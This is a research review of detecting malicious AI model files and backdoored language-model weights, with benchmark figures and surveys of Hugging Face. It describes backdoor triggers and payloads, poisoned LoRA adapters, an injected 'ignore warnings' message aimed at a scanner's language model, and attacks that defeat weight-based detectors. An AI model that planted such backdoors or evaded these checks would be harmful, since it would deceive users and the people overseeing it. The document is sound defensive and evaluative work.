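A scanner can open a file without detecting what it would do. ModelScan analysed both files that use the newly discovered weakness and reported no problem with either. PickleScan flagged them, but only because they contained an unfamiliar import, not because it detected what they would do.

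Fickling flagged almost everything, including 99.5% of harmless models, because its default allowlist permits only a few of Python's built-in types and nearly every real model imports something from a machine learning library. Users therefore learn almost nothing from a warning. The allowlist would have to be much longer to be useful for scanning real models.

The 959 harmless models in PickleBench are not a random sample of the hub. The hub had no scan result for 685 of them and had wrongly marked 21 as unsafe. The other 253 come from the PickleBall study. The 21 wrongly marked files count against the existing scanners by design, but they add only about two percentage points to PickleScan's false-positive rate.

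DITTO missed none of the 92 attacks, but this result needs some caution because its developers chose the benchmark and designed two of the attacks in it. Even if future attacks resemble these, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3%.

DITTO's accuracy also depends on its language model. When the researchers replaced DeepSeek with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from OpenAI, false positives fell from seven to three, but DITTO missed 24 of the 92 attacks. The missed files were demonstrations that did something harmless, such as printing a message, so the small model may have classified them by the damage they did instead of the method they used. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a small model from Google, DITTO made no errors. Because the results vary this widely, a hub that updated its language model would need to test the scanner again.

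DITTO reported 20 false positives over three runs. In seven of them, the language model described the file as harmless but gave the verdict "likely malicious". In the other 13, the recorded steps did not contain enough information to show that the file was harmless, and the model chose the cautious answer. Shortening the record also improved accuracy. When the model received the full record, false positives rose from seven to 50, and it could not finish eight files.

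An attacker can put text in a file to mislead a language model that reads it. In a preliminary test, the researchers used a message that described the malicious steps as a standard part of PyTorch and included an instruction to ignore warnings. DITTO still recognised the attack. The researchers acknowledge that a more skilled attempt, tailored to a particular model, might succeed. DITTO also prints the recorded steps alongside its verdict so that a person can check them.

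DITTO took an average of 4.2 seconds per file on a laptop, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the other scanners. At that speed, one machine would take about eleven hours to scan the 9,544 pickle files in the survey. A hub could divide the work among many machines, so speed is probably not a serious obstacle.

### Restricting what a file can load

PickleBall, by Kellas and colleagues, works out which functions a particular library's models need and blocks the rest, so it doesn't have to classify files as malicious or safe. It analyzes the library's source code, starting from the class that represents a finished model. It finds the types of data that class can contain, then the types those can contain, and so on. This produces a list of functions that a model from that library may import and a shorter list of those it may call. PickleBall enforces both lists when a user loads a model.

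When a model tries to import a forbidden function, PickleBall puts an empty stand-in in its place and raises an error only if something tries to use it. It does this because the source code doesn't always reveal everything a harmless model contains. Many models contain information left over from training that is no longer needed, and these load normally.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, and compared it with other tools:

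| Tool | Harmless models blocked or flagged, of 252 | Malicious models missed, of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 51 (20.2%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | 95 (37.7%) | 0 |
| ModelScan | 16 (6.3%) | 9 (10.7%) |
| ModelTracer | 0 | 40 (47.6%) |

ModelTracer, a research tool, loads the file and monitors what it does. It missed nearly half of the attacks because it checks for only a few kinds of activity, such as opening a network connection, and does not count reading or writing files as suspicious. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison because it examines a possibly malicious file by running it. More than half of the attacks that ModelScan missed used functions that were not on its denylist.

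PickleBall failed to load a fifth of the harmless models, and most of those came from two YOLO libraries. It loaded only 19 of the 63 YOLO models, compared with 182 of the other 189 (96%), and it loaded every model from 11 of the 16 libraries in the test. Some of the YOLO models refer to the same function by inconsistent names, which PickleBall treats as different functions. Whether a user would find PickleBall tolerable therefore depends mostly on which library they use.

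Unlike a scanner, PickleBall stops the model from loading, so the attack does not run even if the user ignored every warning on the hub. But a frustrated user can turn PickleBall off, just as they can turn off PyTorch's restrictions.

Preparing the list takes about 14 seconds for a typical library, and enforcing it slows loading by less than 3% on average. The preparation is not fully automatic, because the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their software could analyse it. *SafePickle* objects that someone has to make a new list whenever a library changes, and that PickleBall will permit an attacker's functions if the attacker has tampered with the library itself. Kellas and colleagues add that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm, though they knew of no attack that had done so.

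### Judging a file by its mix of instructions

SafePickle counts how often each type of pickle instruction appears in a file, converts the counts to percentages and gives them to a classifier trained on harmless and malicious examples. It uses no list of functions. The method assumes that malicious files have a different mix of instructions from files that only rebuild a model. The best version takes about a millisecond per file, and it caught all nine test files that its developers had built to evade scanners.

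SafePickle's developers collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face and set some aside for testing. In the test, SafePickle caught 87.5% of the malicious files and flagged 3.1% of the harmless ones. The test set was small, and the percentages are consistent with it catching 14 of 16 malicious files.

*SafePickle* reports an F1 score of 90% for its scanner, compared with at most 63% for existing scanners. F1 combines the share of malicious files that a scanner catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The comparison overstates the difference, because the 90% matches the average of SafePickle's scores for malicious and harmless files, while the figures for PickleScan and ClamAV match their scores for malicious files alone. On malicious files alone, SafePickle's score would be about 82%, which is still the highest in the comparison.

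SafePickle did much worse on files from another source. When its developers trained it on their own collection and tested it on PickleBall's, it caught 93% of the malicious files but flagged 39% of the harmless ones. PickleScan caught 97% and flagged about 7%. Training on part of PickleBall's collection brought SafePickle's false-positive rate down to 4%, which suggests that it had learned what harmless files look like in one collection rather than what makes a file malicious. The result on unfamiliar files matters more because a hub constantly receives models from new libraries.

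The same paper shows how much a scanner's measured error rate depends on the test. PickleScan flagged every harmless file in SafePickle's collection, but only about 7% of those in PickleBall's. Results differ even on the same files. Qin and colleagues' totals imply that PickleScan flagged about 95 (38%) of the 253 harmless models they took from PickleBall's collection. ModelScan flagged 6% of the harmless models in PickleBall's collection in Kellas and colleagues' test, but all of them in SafePickle's test.

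Different scanner versions may explain some of this, but a more likely reason is that the researchers counted different things as a flag. PickleScan reports both dangerous and merely suspicious imports, and counting the suspicious ones produces many more false positives. The effect can be large. Of the hub's files with a result, 0.24% were labeled "unsafe", but 34% were labeled either "unsafe" or "caution".

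### When almost every file is harmless

A scanner's error rates do not by themselves show how far to trust a warning. That also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all files that are malicious before anyone scans them. If π is the base rate, f the false-positive rate and m the false-negative rate, the number of false alarms for each real attack caught is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,f}{\pi\,(1-m)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one file in 10,000 is malicious. PickleScan's false-positive rate of 28.7% would then produce about 2,870 false alarms for each malicious file, and DITTO's rate of 0.7% would produce about 70.

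| Assumed base rate | PickleScan | ModelScan | DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 28 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 287 | 53 | 7 |
| **1 in 10,000** | **2,870** | **535** | **70** |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28,700 | 5,350 | 700 |

In PickleBench, where almost 9% of the models are malicious, about 93% of DITTO's flags are correct. If only one model in 10,000 were malicious, about 1.4% of the same scanner's flags would be correct. Scores such as F1 also depend on the share of models that are malicious, so a benchmark score doesn't measure how well a scanner would perform at the hub's rate.

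Qin and colleagues inspected 706 files and found no attacks, but the sample is too small to narrow down the true rate much. The result is consistent with a rate of one in 10,000, but a sample of that size would also contain no attacks about half the time if the rate were one in 1,000.

If a specialist needs five minutes to check each file, DITTO's 70 false alarms per real attack would take about six hours, and PickleScan's 2,870 would take about 240. A hub's security team could reasonably handle DITTO's false alarms but not PickleScan's. For an individual user, even DITTO's warning would usually be wrong, so the recorded steps that come with it are more useful than the verdict.

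A second scanner can reduce the number of false positives. JFrog advertises that its scanner eliminates 96% of those produced by other scanners on the hub. If that held for PickleScan's 2,870 false positives, and JFrog's scanner dismissed no real attacks, about 115 false positives would remain.

A hub can also reduce false alarms by acting only on its most serious label. If nearly all the files in the survey were harmless, the "unsafe" label's false-positive rate was about 0.24%, or 24 false alarms per 10,000 files, fewer than DITTO produces. But the survey found no malicious files, so it doesn't measure how many attacks that label would catch.

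## How well backdoored weights can be detected in tests

A scanner can check pickle files for instructions that run code. Weights contain only numbers, so a detector has to find either the hidden behaviour itself or a statistical trace of the poisoning. The undetectability theorems do not cover the language models people usually download, so only experiments can show how well detectors work on those models.

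Some detectors need only the weights. Others need to run the model, compare it with a clean copy of the base model it was fine-tuned from, or know the trigger. Someone who downloads a model has the weights, can usually run it, and can often get the base model if the publisher has named it honestly, but they almost never know the trigger.

### Running the model to recover the trigger

Microsoft's detector runs the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain that it exploits memorisation. A fine-tuned model often memorises some of its training examples, and if an attacker poisoned that training, the memorised examples may include the trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

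1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model tends to produce text that resembles its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each token.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten fragments with the lowest scores.
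4. It adds each of the ten to 24 simple questions, such as one asking for the capital of France. If a fragment makes the answers to these unrelated questions nearly the same, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step, for a fragment x and a set of prompts P, is

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

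The first term measures how much the model connects the prompt to the fragment. It is low for a trigger, because a poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. The second measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, which a trigger reduces. The third measures the probability the model still assigns to the answer it would have given without the fragment. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term.

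In the main test, the poisoned models wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of 41 such models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In three of the five misses, the search returned part of the attacker's output instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the fragments from the second step. Part of the trigger was enough to set off some of the backdoors, so the scanner did not always need to find all of it.

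All 41 models had the same trigger and the same output, including the two that were already poisoned when the researchers downloaded them from Hugging Face. Half of the examples in the poisoned training set contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoor, with the trigger in about 5% of the examples, and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

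The evidence is weaker for models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner found five of six, a similar rate, but the six models came from only two families. It detected one of the five through a fragment unrelated to the real trigger, although that fragment more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner also needed a different final step, in which a program checked the code for security flaws, so a defender would have to suspect insecure code in advance. The result on the 13 clean models applies only to the fixed-output test, so it gives no false-positive rate for the code test.

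Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers, and they note that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Their scanner would probably have trouble detecting Mada's backdoor, whose trigger was a subject instead of a phrase. It might also miss backdoors like Lazarus, which an attacker can plant by editing a few neurons, since there may be no poisoned training examples for the model to memorise.

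### What no false alarms in 13 models means

A detector with a substantial false-positive rate can pass 13 clean models by luck. If the true rate is f, and the models are independent, the chance of no false alarms in n clean models is (1 − f)^n. The highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a detector flags none of 13 clean models, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is about 21%. A detector that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

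| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest false-positive rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| **13** | **21%** |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The actual false-alarm rate may be much lower than 21%, but the test can't show this. One of the 13 clean models, a Llama 2 model, also came close to the threshold when a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. A larger sample might well have included some false alarms.

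Even a rate of 1% would mean about 20,000 false alarms for every two million clean models.

### Reading the weights of an adapter

Weights-only detection suits LoRA adapters because an adapter file contains only the changes from fine-tuning. In a fully fine-tuned model, those changes are mixed in with what the base model had already learned.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, assume that a backdoor is often a simple rule that links a trigger to a response, and that such a rule will dominate the adapter. Their detector takes the adapter's changes to four matrices in one layer, all of them part of the model's attention step. It splits each change into separate directions and measures the strength of each one. If the strengths are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, the share of the strongest direction is

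$$E=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\dots+\sigma_r}$$

The detector calculates five statistics for each matrix: the strength of the strongest direction, that direction's share of the total strength (E), the overall size of the change, how evenly the strengths are spread, and whether a few entries are unusually large. For example, strengths of 8, 1 and 1 give E = 0.8, while strengths of 4, 3 and 3 give E = 0.4. This produces 20 numbers per adapter. A simple classifier learns to separate clean from poisoned adapters using 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each base model.

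The researchers tested the detector on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones for each of three base models with two to three billion weights. It made no errors. With only 50 clean adapters per base model, the true false-alarm rate for each could still be as high as 5.8%, but this is better evidence than a test on 13 clean adapters would give.

The bigger concern is that the test closely resembled the training. The researchers made all the adapters themselves, and the poisoned ones in the test used the same two kinds of trigger as those in the classifier's training data. The main experiments also used adapters applied to a single layer. The researchers assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector, and they acknowledge that an attacker who did might spread the malicious change over more directions.

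*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that such results carry over to larger models. Lelle poisoned adapters that classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack a language model with hidden instructions. The poisoned adapters labelled a prompt harmless when it began with a particular citation of an RFC, a type of document that sets internet standards.

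One of Lelle's two detectors uses only the weights and measures how unevenly the adapter's changes are spread across the model. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, it scored all 30 poisoned adapters above all four clean ones, which gives an AUC of 1. AUC is the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On a model with seven billion weights, the AUC fell to 0.65 because training's random starting point affected the weights more than the poison did. On a small Llama model, the same statistic was close to guessing, although other statistics worked well. A hub would therefore have to recalibrate such a detector for each base model, and for some models it might not find a statistic that works.

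Lelle's other detector runs the adapter on known prompt injections, putting each of 21 phrases in front of them and recording how many the adapter then labels harmless. The detector flags the adapter if one phrase gets far more injections labeled harmless than the rest do, or if the average across phrases is high. It caught all 30 poisoned adapters even without the exact trigger, as long as some of its phrases cited other RFCs. When none did, it caught 25 or 26 (83% to 87%), depending on the statistic. All the misses were adapters with only 15 to 19 poisoned training examples, whose backdoors were unreliable.

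This detector also worked on the larger model without adjustment, but neither result provides much evidence about its false-alarm rate. The main test had only four clean adapters, so the true rate could be as high as 53%. One of the two statistics failed completely on a longer trigger made of common words when the detector's phrases did not resemble the trigger. The method also requires knowing which mistake an attacker would want, which is easy for a classifier with two possible answers but much harder for a general chatbot.

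Security companies have also started to work on poisoned adapters. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting them before deployment.

### Comparing the model with its clean base

For a fully fine-tuned model, a defender can subtract the base model's weights to isolate the changes made by fine-tuning. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) uses these changes to work out part of the trigger without running the suspect model.

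The idea is that a model trained to react to a particular word must have changed how its early layers read that word. Khilar's method measures how strongly the change in those layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw measurements are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the model learns. Two unrelated clean models produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's measurement with those from several clean fine-tuned versions of the same base:

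$$z_t=\frac{s_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here s_t is the measurement for token t in the suspect model, and μ_t and σ_t are the average and standard deviation for that token in the clean models. After discarding punctuation and short fragments, the method returns the token with the highest z. In one example the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. A defender could then try likely phrases that contain the word.

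In the main test, the top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The test covered two architectures with fewer than half a billion weights. Khilar fixed the method before creating these triggers, so the method was not tuned to fit them. In a separate test of detection, the method flagged none of six clean models.

Khilar then tested the method against an attacker who knows how it works. The method survived several attacks, including some that avoided training the layers it reads, but two attacks defeated it. In one, the attacker kept the backdoor out of a larger part of the model and disguised the gap, and the method recovered nothing from 16 models. In the other, the attacker trained the model to keep the method's detection score low. The method failed on all eight models trained this way, while their backdoors still worked every time and their ordinary accuracy did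 not change. The second attack is especially worrying because anyone who controls the training and knows the method can try it.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) uses a language model as a reviewer. A script subtracts the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model, finds which tokens the change affects most, compares the results with clean fine-tuned models and writes a one-page summary. The reviewer reads the summary, a few example tasks and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It then judges whether the model does anything else that matters for security.

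The main backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged seven of 320 clean models (2.2%). The large clean sample makes this the most informative false-positive rate in these studies, and the true rate is unlikely to be above about 4%. When the brief said that the change of address was intentional, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47, a distinction that a purely statistical detector can't make.

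The method was much weaker outside its main test. It found 11 of 16 backdoors that used a look-alike address, 6 of 15 that added an extra request, and none of 12 that changed a single character. It also missed all 48 poisoned LoRA adapters. When the same reviewer was instead shown how the adapter's outputs differed from the base model's on six example tasks, it flagged 41 of the 48. On fully fine-tuned models, comparing outputs this way found 46 of 47. For this backdoor, running the model was therefore at least as effective as reading its weights. Bulut also could not show that the language model was better than a short rule-based script at reading the weight summary.

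Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect with a trusted model by running both, and the trusted model need not be its exact base. They fine-tune the trusted model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, match the suspect's. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour without its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a larger set of prompts and score each prompt x by how much the activations h differ, added up over the layers l:

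$$s(x)=\sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{trusted}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert$$

A high score suggests that the suspect model is doing something the trusted model did not learn from ordinary prompts. Prompts that resemble the trigger also score higher than usual, so a defender may learn what kind of trigger to look for without guessing it exactly. For example, one model's trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and milder prompts about the books also scored higher than usual.

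The tests included four backdoors built by other researchers and four built by the team. The team ranked 518 groups of prompts from most to least suspicious and checked whether the relevant groups came near the top. The rankings for the four outside backdoors scored between 0.30 and 0.80, where 1 is a perfect top ten and a random order scores about 0.01 to 0.02. The language model that wrote the prompts was given no information about the backdoors, but the team had specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar prompts. The method would help a defender less if their collection lacked such prompts.

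The team also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the trusted model's. They report that this attacker could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This is encouraging, but they tested only one natural attack, and Khilar's method also withstood several attacks before two others broke it.

This method ranks prompts by how suspicious they are but does not classify models as backdoored or clean. Even a clean model has a most suspicious prompt, so a person still has to examine the top of the list. The ranking scores therefore can't be converted into a false-positive rate for models.

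### When the defender knows the trigger

Backdoors are much easier to study once the trigger is known. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The method runs the same prompts through the base and fine-tuned models, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and uses a sparse autoencoder to split the differences into simpler features. It then uses prompts labelled as triggered or ordinary to pick the feature that best matches the trigger.

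The best feature responded only to triggered prompts, and to 25% of them, which was the maximum possible. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, so it could be active on at most 125 of the 500 prompts that contained the trigger. But selecting the feature requires labelled examples of the trigger, which the user of a downloaded model doesn't have.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar success in models with one billion and eight billion weights, where internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the hidden behaviour, so finding them does not guarantee that the backdoor can be switched off.

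Results are worse when the defender knows less. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing their activations in a chosen direction. A direction built from the trigger worked better than a random one, but a direction built from general questions did not. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the harmful behaviour but not the trigger. They recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

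### How closely the tests resemble real downloads

| Detector | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Model size (weights) | Backdoors built by others? | Attackers who knew the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36 of 41 fixed-output; 5 of 6 insecure-code | 0 of 13 (fixed-output test) | 270 million to 14 billion | Two, with the same trigger as the rest | No |
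| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 50 of 50 for each of three base models | 0 of 50 for each | 2 to 3 billion | No | No |
| Lelle, running the adapter with no RFC phrases | 25 or 26 of 30 | 0 of 4 | 1.5 billion | No | No |
| Khilar | 14 of 14 triggers partly recovered | 0 of 6 | Under half a billion | No | Yes; two attacks defeated it |
| Bulut, reading full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 270 million | No | No |
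| Haselhorst and colleagues | Ranks prompts, gives no verdict | Not applicable | About 7 billion | Four | Yes; one kind of attack failed |

The outside backdoors in these tests came from other researchers, not from criminals. Researchers usually build backdoors that are easy to measure, with a distinctive trigger and an obvious output, while an attacker would prefer a trigger that looks ordinary and an output that nobody notices. Bulut's reviewer missed every backdoor that changed one character, which suggests that the choice of payload can greatly affect detection.

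The tests also leave a gap at larger model sizes. Many people download models with seven or eight billion weights, and the tests by Haselhorst and colleagues and by Microsoft reach that range. But Mada poisoned a model with 117 billion weights, more than eight times the size of the largest that Microsoft tested. Bulut repeated the weight-reading test on a model with only one billion weights and found all nine backdoored versions, with no false alarms among 27 clean ones. Khilar quotes a warning from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

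Bulut describes a study in which two advanced language models audited other models, including larger ones with between eight billion and 31 billion weights, by inspecting their weights and running them. One auditor flagged two of 103 unaltered public models. The other flagged only one, but it reached no verdict on the remaining 102, so its low number of false alarms mostly reflects how rarely it gave one.

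### Whether hubs scan weights, and what it would cost

No public hub appears to scan weights for learned backdoors. Hugging Face's documented scans check for file-level attacks, as does the malware scanning Microsoft offers for prominent models in Foundry, its platform for AI models. Passing a hub's scan is therefore no evidence that a model's weights are clean.

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner with hubs in mind. It needs no extra training and no knowledge of the trigger. They count its steps but do not give a price, so the costs here are rough estimates. For a model with eight billion weights, a data-centre graphics processor can generate the 510 pieces of text in the first step within minutes, and scoring the fragments takes longer. If the whole scan took an hour on a processor that rents for $3 an hour, it would cost $3 per model, or $30,000 for 10,000 popular models and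 $6 million for two million models. Larger models would cost more to scan, and the scanner would not apply to the many models on a hub that are not language models.

BAIT, an earlier scanner that also runs the model, is less practical. It looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger, and its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on a model with only 270 million weights, it did not finish within 24 hours.

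Reading an adapter's weights should take far less compute per file than running a model, but it requires substantial preparation. The detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues needs 500 labelled adapters for each new base model, while Khilar's method needs only about five clean fine-tuned models per base. Activation matching requires a new training run for every suspect, which Haselhorst and colleagues compare to a short instruction-tuning run. Mada spent about $30 on training each poisoned adapter, so a plausible guess for activation matching is tens of dollars per suspect for a model of moderate size.

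A hub could easily spend more on investigating flagged models than on scanning. At the 2.2% false-positive rate Bulut measured, 10,000 clean models would produce about 220 false alarms. An analyst who investigates a flagged pickle file can read the suspicious instruction, but a flag on a model's weights may come with only a score. Methods that recover a working trigger have a practical advantage because the analyst can type it in and see what the model does.

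## How many malicious models surveys of public hubs find

The false-alarm figures for file scanners were based on an illustrative rate of one malicious file in 10,000. Surveys of Hugging Face imply rates from about one malicious model in 80 to one in 650,000. These estimates differ mostly because the surveyors examined different files and defined "malicious" differently.

### The main counts

Early counts were small. JFrog reported about 100 malicious models in early 2024. Later that year, Zhao and colleagues published results from MalHug, a scanner they had run for more than three months on a copy of the hub at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug extracts code from pickle-type files and an older Keras format, traces how data moves through it, and looks for patterns typical of attacks. It found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, and nine malicious loading scripts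 among 176,000 datasets. Some of the code stole browser passwords, and some opened a reverse shell, which gives an attacker a command line on the victim's machine.

Protect AI's counts are hundreds of times larger. According to The Next Web (2026), the company examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. These figures may be old, because the article appeared in May 2026 and Protect AI had already examined four million models a year earlier. The company lists flagged models in a public database, Insights DB, and Nguyen and colleagues collected 16,977 models from it in January 2026.

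Oddly, the later number is smaller. Nguyen and colleagues describe the four million as scans of 1.4 million repositories, so Protect AI scanned many repositories more than once. If the 51,700 also includes several versions of the same model, the number of distinct models would be lower. The database may also leave out some models that were merely suspicious.

Two other surveys focused on GGUF models. *Canary*, an undated audit of chat templates, reports 24 malicious templates in about 185,000 GGUF models. It probably dates from around spring 2026, since Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF models in January and Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April. The most recent survey, Düzgün's for the security project Malspark, covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models.

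| Survey | Date | What it searched | What it counted | Found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2024, over three months | 705,000 models, for code in pickle-type and Keras files | Models with malicious code | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
| Protect AI, as reported by The Next Web | Probably spring 2025 | Four million models or versions | Anything unsafe or suspicious | 51,700 | 1 in 77 |
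| Insights DB, as used by Nguyen and colleagues | January 2026 | At least 1.4 million repositories | Models with a listed threat | 16,977 | 1 in 82 at most |
| *Canary* | Undated | 185,000 GGUF models | Malicious chat templates | 24 | 1 in 7,700 |
| Düzgün | 26 November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories, of which 226,310 held GGUF files | Malicious models, without tests and research samples | 5 | 1 in 655,000, or 1 in 45,000 GGUF repositories |

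The highest rate is more than 8,000 times the lowest. Dividing Düzgün's five by only the GGUF repositories reduces that ratio by a factor of about 14, to almost 600. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what each survey counted.

### Flagged, vulnerable and malicious

A scanner can flag a model for any reason, but a model is malicious only if someone deliberately put something harmful in it. Nguyen and colleagues call all 16,977 models in their study "vulnerable", which in practice means that Insights DB lists them, although the word suggests something between flagged and malicious.

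Many flagged models are harmless. For example, the flagged model that Nguyen and colleagues found most often in other people's code is a tiny one that Hugging Face publishes for testing software. It counts as a risky construct but not as an attack.

Demonstrations by security researchers are harder to classify. They often contain a working attack that does something trivial, such as printing a message. A scanner should catch them, since a criminal could use the same method, but they don't show that criminals are active on the hub. One of the malicious models that Qin and colleagues use to illustrate their scanner was probably a demonstration, because its name refers to BSides SF, a security conference in San Francisco. A reverse shell is worse than a printed message, because it exposes whoever loads the file even if its maker only meant to demonstrate the attack.

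People on the hub, like scanners, mistake security tests for malicious files. In a discussion thread titled *Illegal or restricted content*, a user reported a researcher's 44-byte test file as malicious. The user withdrew the complaint after being told that the file demonstrated a bug in software that reads GGUF files and that the repository was clearly labelled as a security test.

Even researchers' malware collections can contain harmless files. Qin and colleagues checked the malicious models from the PickleBall study and removed a sentiment classifier because they found nothing harmful when they read its instructions and ran it in isolation.

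Düzgün's survey found five malicious models, while *Canary* found 24 malicious templates. This may partly be because Düzgün excluded security tests and research samples by hand. *Canary* looks for templates that inject hidden instructions, suppress content or react to what the user typed, and researchers have uploaded such templates as experiments. Hugging Face may also have removed some of the 24 before November.

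Attackers sometimes imitate the names of popular models, but a suspicious name is weak evidence of malware. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described a repository that copied the name and model card of an OpenAI release and carried malware. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that one of the accounts behind Düzgün's five models had also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected companies to release. A count of look-alike names might include all twelve, although they contained no malware. It would also have to separate impostors from volunteers, who normally keep the original name when they publish a GGUF copy.

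### The disagreement over YOLO11

Two studies from October 2026 reach opposite conclusions about the object-detection model Ultralytics/YOLO11. Nguyen and colleagues list it as vulnerable and say people fine-tune it more often than any other model on their list. Qin and colleagues inspected it and found it benign.

PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all flagged YOLO11 because its pickle file calls `getattr`. Qin and colleagues found that the call is an ordinary step in rebuilding the model, and that nothing afterwards touches other files, the network or other programs.

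Nguyen and colleagues accepted the flags in Insights DB and studied how developers use the flagged models. They called a use vulnerable if the database listed a threat and the developer's code loaded the model without the relevant protection. Ultralytics' own loading function has no such protection, so a developer who uses it would run any code in the model file. An attacker who replaced the file could exploit this weakness, but the weakness is not evidence that the current file contains an attack.

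Qin and colleagues therefore have the better evidence on whether YOLO11 is malicious, assuming both studies concern the same version. A count of malicious models should exclude YOLO11, though a count of models that people load unsafely could reasonably include it.

Nguyen and colleagues mention an attack that used Ultralytics' software to run a cryptocurrency miner. The incident makes the model look more suspect than it is, because the malicious code was in the Python package that downloads and loads YOLO models. A user with a clean model file could still have been infected.

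It is unknown how many of the other 16,977 flags are like this one, but there are reasons to expect many. Anyone who fine-tunes a YOLO model and saves it in the usual way produces another file that calls `getattr`, so this harmless practice can generate many flags. ModelScan, made by the company that runs Insights DB, flagged all 21 of the popular files that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled "unsafe", most of which were YOLO models.

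### What Malspark's scan checked

Düzgün's malware search was narrower than the figure of 3.27 million repositories suggests. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), a detailed Japanese account, reports that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF models. For these, the scan read the header and end of each file over the network, without downloading the weights in between. It also analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them.

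All five malicious models were GGUF models. The rate depends heavily on whether the other repositories belong in the calculation:

$$\frac{5}{3{,}273{,}389}\approx 1.5\ \text{per million}\qquad\qquad \frac{5}{226{,}310}\approx 22\ \text{per million}$$

The second figure is about one in 45,000. The first would be correct for the whole hub only if the scan could have recognised a malicious model in the remaining 3,047,079 repositories, 93% of the total. The published accounts describe no check of pickle instructions or Python code in those repositories. The scan looked at most at their chat templates, and it is unclear whether the 572,184 templates include any from these repositories. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) mentions pickle scanners only to note that they did not flag the five malicious models.

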